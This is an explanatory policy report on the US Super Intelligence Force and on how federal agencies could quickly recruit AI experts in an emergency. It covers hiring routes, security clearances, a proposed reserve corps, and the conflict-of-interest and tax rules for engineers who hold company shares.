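Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new group to coordinate AI policy, on 4 October 2026, days after the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and to consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says that it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, so the report would be due in early February 2027. No statute gives the group powers of its own, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

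All four members already held senior federal posts, so Trump could form the group in a day without recruiting anyone.

| Member | Federal post | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of national intelligence | Corporate lawyer; chairman of the SEC, 2017–2020; chairman of the investment firm Apollo; chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Solicitor general of Virginia; Senate counsel |
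| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer of the Pentagon | Junior banker at Goldman Sachs; chief business officer of Uber, 2013–2017 |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm |

Clayton has never worked in the technology industry. AFP reports that he represented Goldman Sachs during the 2008 crisis and Barclays when it bought assets from the bankrupt Lehman Brothers. He does have an engineering degree and helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice. Kupor and Michael know technology companies from the business side. Based on the careers Mint lists, all four members studied law and none has worked as an AI researcher.

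That may suit a group whose main job is to coordinate agencies. Clayton has already taken a position on one of the largest questions before the group. In September he called AI a "national security issue" and rejected calls to pause development, arguing that other countries would continue. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that putting Clayton and Michael in charge treats the safety of AI models as a security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

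The public announcements name nobody below the four members. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's, under a memo dated 13 October and released on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) names Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, who report to the attorney general, as its leaders. The other members come from the department, including the FBI and the National Security Division, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

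Trump has asked the science council, which Sacks co-chairs, for a separate report on AI's risks. The council's members have the industry knowledge that Clayton's group lacks, but at least one of them runs a company whose products the report would cover.

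## Recruiting AI experts in an emergency

The Super Intelligence Force needed no new recruits. But if someone stole a powerful AI model, or used one to attack hospitals, the government would need engineers who understood that model, and most of them work for private companies. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study published by the Institute for Law & AI in November 2025, found that agencies' usual ways of bringing in such people take months, although an emergency could require outside help within days.

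### Where the experts are

The institute interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits. It concluded that companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, while CAISI had just over 20 staff in total. These numbers are rough because companies are reluctant to reveal who works on what.

Experts can also come from outside the companies. MITRE and RAND run federally funded research centers, which are private organizations that work mainly for government sponsors. They already have contracts and many staff with security clearances, so the institute considers them the easiest to call on. University researchers are less likely to own company shares, but they are scattered and less used to urgent work. Nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI models, have specialized skills but few people. None of these groups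 has as much practical experience with the newest models as the companies that build them.

### Why the fast routes are slow

Three of the routes available in 2008 could still bring in experts without a competitive examination. They routinely take three to six months, because an agency also has to find the right person, agree on terms, check for conflicts of interest and arrange a clearance. Issuing a building pass and a computer normally takes a few more weeks. The Treasury ran into the same problem in 2008, even with direct-hire authority.

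The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits but not from for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. The lender can also end the assignment at any time, so it might promise an expert in advance and then recall her when an emergency made her more valuable to her employer.

An agency can appoint experts and consultants from any employer, and they can work unpaid while their companies keep paying them. But they may not do the work of regular employees or fill in when the agency is short of staff. An agency with four people testing models might therefore struggle to justify appointing the ten more testers it would need in a crisis.

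Schedule A has a version for a "critical hiring need" that avoids this restriction. The institute thinks an agency could use it within days or a couple of weeks. The appointment lasts 30 days, and the agency can extend it once for another 30. The government has to pay the full salary, and the expert can't work unpaid.

Agencies could bring in experts faster if they signed contracts before an emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already arranges disaster supplies this way. An agency could put AI experts on retainer and pay only for the hours they worked. Setting up a large contract of this kind usually takes several months or more, and each order under it can take a few weeks.

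### Clearances and citizenship

Paulson's recruits handled information that could move markets, but AI experts might also need access to military or intelligence secrets. A Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Interim clearances can be granted sooner, but some agencies limit them so heavily that the recruit can do little useful work.

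Past drug use can also disqualify people. Federal standards count marijuana use even where state law allows it, and agencies differ on how many years must pass before they overlook it. The institute thinks this particularly affects recruiting from Silicon Valley.

Noncitizens cannot get a normal clearance, which excludes many more experts. They earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share who are ineligible is smaller.

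Just Security suggests that AI companies vet employees according to what they can access. Most staff would need only basic checks, while the few who could move a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) would face much closer scrutiny. The government could do the same with recruits. Someone studying a model that anyone can use may not need a clearance, so a noncitizen could help with that work.

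### The reserve corps and its alternatives

The Institute for Law & AI's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. An agency would choose experts in advance, arrange their clearances and train them together, perhaps twice a year. They would work in their ordinary jobs until an emergency, then serve for days or weeks as special government employees (SGEs). The government would pay them at civil service rates, and their companies could make up the difference from their usual salaries.

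The institute doesn't estimate the total cost, but pay and clearances would probably be a small part of it. If the corps called up 200 people for 60 working days each, their pay would come to roughly $7.5 million at the maximum rate for experts, which is about $163,000 a year. A first Top Secret clearance costs a little over $5,000, so clearing the whole group would cost just over $1 million. The corps would also need a permanent office to recruit and train people and keep their clearances current.

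Deciding where to put the corps is harder. The White House would attract applicants, but a new president could easily abandon a program based there. The Department of Homeland Security has experience with emergencies, but several researchers at leading AI companies told the institute they would be less willing to work for that department. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, understands the technology but has little experience with crises.

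The corps would also depend on employers to release people. A company whose model had caused the emergency would want to keep its best engineers, and its rivals might be using theirs to check their own models for the same weakness. Legal protection for reservists' jobs would stop companies from firing them for serving, but it would give reservists little reason to defy managers who wanted them to stay.

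*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 paper by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, proposes something similar, a part-time reserve attached to the US Tech Force whose members would also be SGEs. Congress would authorize $100 million for a Pentagon pilot to cover pay and clearances, and the defense secretary could start a smaller version under existing law. The paper separately asks for $50 million to cover a third of Tech Force salaries. For 1,000 people, that is $50,000 each.

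This plan would be quicker to start because it builds on an existing program. But it is mainly meant to help the Pentagon adopt AI, so its reservists might not be the people who could contain a dangerous model. Salvador and colleagues also don't explain how reservists who kept their shares and jobs would handle decisions about their own companies. Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, would still apply to them.

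### How AI experts differ from the bankers

Paulson could recruit from many banks, investment funds and law firms, and he could find people like Jester who had left their firm years earlier. Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in AI because only a few companies build the most advanced models. If the government took one company's model off the market, that company's customers could switch to the others. An engineer from a rival might therefore gain from a harsh decision, just as an engineer from the company itself would gain from a lenient one.

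AI experts' shares are also harder to deal with than bankers' shares were. A banker with ordinary shares in a listed bank could sell them on any trading day, though perhaps at a terrible price. AI staff often have stock options or shares that become theirs only if they stay for several years. Under federal ethics guidance, such an interest can create a conflict as soon as the company grants it, even if the employee cannot sell it yet. If the company is private, she may also have trouble selling the shares she already owns. Many bankers had deferred shares too, so the difference is one of degree.

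Many AI experts are foreign nationals, which makes recruitment harder, a problem that barely mattered in 2008. Their nationality can also limit what they can do if they stay at their companies. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the company had to cut off access for its foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. A similar order during an emergency could stop some of the people who know a model best from helping to repair it.

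A banker who could value one bank's mortgage securities could usually value another's. Some AI skills also transfer between companies, such as testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack. But only a company's own staff are likely to know how it trained a model and why its safeguards failed. The government would know whom to call, but those employees would probably have the most serious conflicts of interest. The New York Fed faced a milder version of this problem when it hired BlackRock, which had already valued AIG's assets for AIG.

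Political hostility to particular companies makes recruiting even harder. In 2008 the public was angry with Wall Street in general, but Paulson could still hire from Goldman. The White House, by contrast, reportedly removed Burns because he had worked at Anthropic. If officials reject everyone from a company they dislike, they may lose the only people who understand its model. Excluding one company also doesn't prevent favoritism, because officials may then rely more heavily on its competitors.

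One advantage of recruiting AI experts is that others can often check their work, for example by repeating a test on the same model. Nobody could rerun the negotiations with AIG's counterparties to find out whether a tougher official would have won a discount.

### An engineer with $8 million of shares

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a private AI company has $8 million of unvested shares, which she will lose if she leaves. Criminals use the company's newest model to break into hospital computers. The government wants her for 60 days to find out how the criminals got past the model's safeguards, and the company agrees to hold her job open.

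| Route | Does section 208 apply? | Can her company keep paying her? | Could she get tax relief on a forced sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular employee | Yes | No | Yes, on capital gains |
| SGE | Yes | Yes | No |
| Individual contractor | No | Yes, unless the contract forbids it | No |
| Employee of a hired firm | No | Yes, if it is the firm hired | No |
| Unpaid adviser | Yes, if appointed | Yes | No, if she is an SGE |

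A 60-day job would normally make her an SGE, so she would be a **regular employee** only if the agency expected to need her for longer than the SGE limit. Under Section 208, her shares would then create a conflict of interest, and so would the company's own financial interests, because she still had a job there. She could not decide, or even advise on, whether to order the model offline, who was to blame, or whether the company's repair was good enough.

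She couldn't solve this by selling her shares, because she doesn't own them yet. Resigning would end her ties to the company but cost her $8 million. If the company gave her the shares early to avoid that loss, they might count as illegal outside pay for government work. Without a waiver, she could do little more than teach officials how AI safeguards work in general or help with unrelated matters.

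A waiver would be hard to defend because waivers are allowed only for minor conflicts, and her shares are worth more than 500 times the $15,000 exemption in force during the bailout.

As a special government employee (SGE), she could accept her company's salary and receive her shares early. But section 208 would still apply to her, and her job would create a conflict even if she sold every share. The government could instead put her on a formal advisory committee, where she could get a waiver under the looser test. She could then recommend a repair or a shutdown, and regular officials would decide.

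If the government hired the AI expert as an individual contractor, she would be in the same position as Jester. She could keep her shares while advising on whether the model should return to the market, and her contract would be the main limit on what she could do. As in Jester's case, there would be no waiver for the public to examine.

The government would need to be careful about how it used her. If officials supervised her daily, as they would an employee, the arrangement would probably be a "personal services contract", which an agency may sign only with specific permission from Congress. Contractors also may not make official decisions, but she would in effect be making them if nobody at the agency understood the model well enough to question her advice.

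If the government **hired the engineer's company**, she could investigate and repair the model while keeping her salary and shares. The contract would have to address an organizational conflict of interest, because the company would be investigating its own product. It would be safer to hire a nonprofit or research center to investigate and have her answer its questions as the company's representative. She would not need a government appointment, and everyone would know whom she worked for, but the company and its lawyers could influence what she said.

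If the agency appointed her as an expert, section 208 would apply even if she were unpaid. If officials only telephoned her for advice, it generally would not apply, and there might be no record of what she told them, as with Paulson's calls to Goldman. Agencies generally cannot accept volunteer work without legal authority, but an exception for emergencies that threaten life or property might cover an attack on hospitals.

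An appointment could also restrict her work afterward. Section 207 would permanently ban her from representing the company to the government about the incident, though she could still repair the model in private. Some employers are more cautious than the law requires. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers, for example, think an employee who works on a matter as an SGE must stay out of it after returning. An AI company with the same policy might have to keep her off her own project.

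### Who gets tax relief

When the government makes officials sell investments, they can ask for a certificate that postpones the capital gains tax, but they must get it before they sell. According to a 2004 notice from the Office of Government Ethics, they must put the money into US government securities or diversified funds within 60 days.

The relief would not help the engineer under any of the five routes, because she has nothing to sell. If her shares are the usual kind, tax law will treat their value as wages when she receives them. The Code of Federal Regulations limits the relief to capital gains and gives the example of a Commerce Department employee who cannot use it for stock from an employee benefit plan.

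A colleague who had bought shares years earlier for almost nothing might save more. On an $8 million gain, a 20 percent tax would be $1.6 million, which he could postpone if he became a regular employee. But the definition of an "eligible person" in the U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements* excludes SGEs, so most people who would serve for only 60 days couldn't postpone the tax. Extending the relief to them would encourage them to sell without weakening any conflict rule, though it wouldn't help people with unvested shares.

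### Do strict rules keep experts away?

The Institute for Law & AI argues that few people would sell their shares for a few weeks of public service, and that losing those who refuse could make the government's response slower and worse. Pay adds to the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much as the limit. Someone taking such a large pay cut may not want to give up shares as well.

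It is plausible that conflict-of-interest rules deter experts, but nobody has measured how many. Treasury officials recalled losing candidates over their investments in 2008, but the department kept no count. Salvador and colleagues also call divestment a deterrent, but they cite only the conflict regulation, which doesn't show how people respond to it. The Tech Force attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, even though its members are ordinary employees subject to the full rules. But most of its posts are for people early in their careers, so the figure is weak evidence of how senior engineers with millions of dollars in shares would respond.

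The institute argues that looser rules might be safe in an emergency because recruits would serve only briefly and most would do technical work without making policy. The 2008 crisis is strong evidence that brief service isn't a safeguard. Officials settled the terms for the banks and for AIG's counterparties within days, and a recruit can affect billions of dollars in less time than the ethics office needs to review her investments.

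The second reason is stronger for some jobs than others. Removing malicious code from a hospital's computers is a technical task with little room for favoritism. Finding out why a model's safeguards failed may also be technical, but the answer could determine who pays for the damage and whether the company can keep selling the model.

The institute acknowledges that the rules may matter even more for people who keep their company jobs while serving. It calls for more research on how to change them but doesn't propose a specific exemption. That research could examine a Pentagon exchange program that has been able to borrow staff from private companies since Congress authorized it in legislation for fiscal year 2017. Both the institute and Salvador and colleagues want a similar program across the government, but neither explains how the Pentagon's has handled conflicts of interest.

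### Choosing safeguards

Early disclosure is the easiest safeguard to add. Reservists could list their shares, job offers and outside income when they joined. The ethics office couldn't resolve every conflict in advance, because nobody would know which company's model would be involved. But when an emergency began, it could quickly identify the reservists without a stake in that company.

Recusing experts from decisions about their own company works well for many tasks. An engineer from one AI company could help a hospital recover from an attack that used another company's model. But if officials were deciding whether to restrict that model, her company might gain customers from the restriction, so recusal would have to cover some decisions about competitors too. Recusal would also exclude the people who know the model best, so the government would need a way to question them without letting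 them decide.

The SEC's accounting reviewers found far fewer errors when even one member of a team had worked for the company's auditor, so adding a few outsiders to a team led by an AI company's engineers might not be enough. It would be better to have a second team repeat the important tests without anyone from the company. Staff from rival companies could help, but they might learn trade secrets, so nonprofits and research centers are safer places to recruit from.

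**Publishing waivers** takes little time. An official who thinks an expert is indispensable despite a conflict of interest should be able to write a page explaining why and listing what the expert may not do. If the details would help attackers, the agency could publish a short version at once and the rest later. The same rule should cover individual contractors. Prompt publication would let Congress and the press challenge the decision while it still matters.

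Cooling-off periods work badly in this kind of emergency. AI models change so quickly that a long break before government service would leave recruits with outdated knowledge. Requiring a break afterward would make no sense for reservists, who are supposed to return to their companies. The existing ban on representing the company about the same incident is more practical. The evidence for a real two-year break after government service is stronger for people who leave their companies for longer government jobs.

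**Keeping the decision with civil servants** matters most when the best expert has a conflict of interest, but it works only if those civil servants can judge the expert's advice. Under federal contracting guidance, agencies should keep enough in-house expertise to evaluate what contractors recommend. CAISI's small staff could evaluate outside advice on a few urgent questions, but probably not during several incidents at once.

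The Federation of American Scientists proposes a permanent, federally funded AI laboratory that could recruit on better terms than the civil service. A small version with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Its staff could give officials a second opinion from outside the AI companies, though they would not be civil servants. Research centers of this kind have taken about 12 to 18 months to set up, so the government would have to start well before the emergency.
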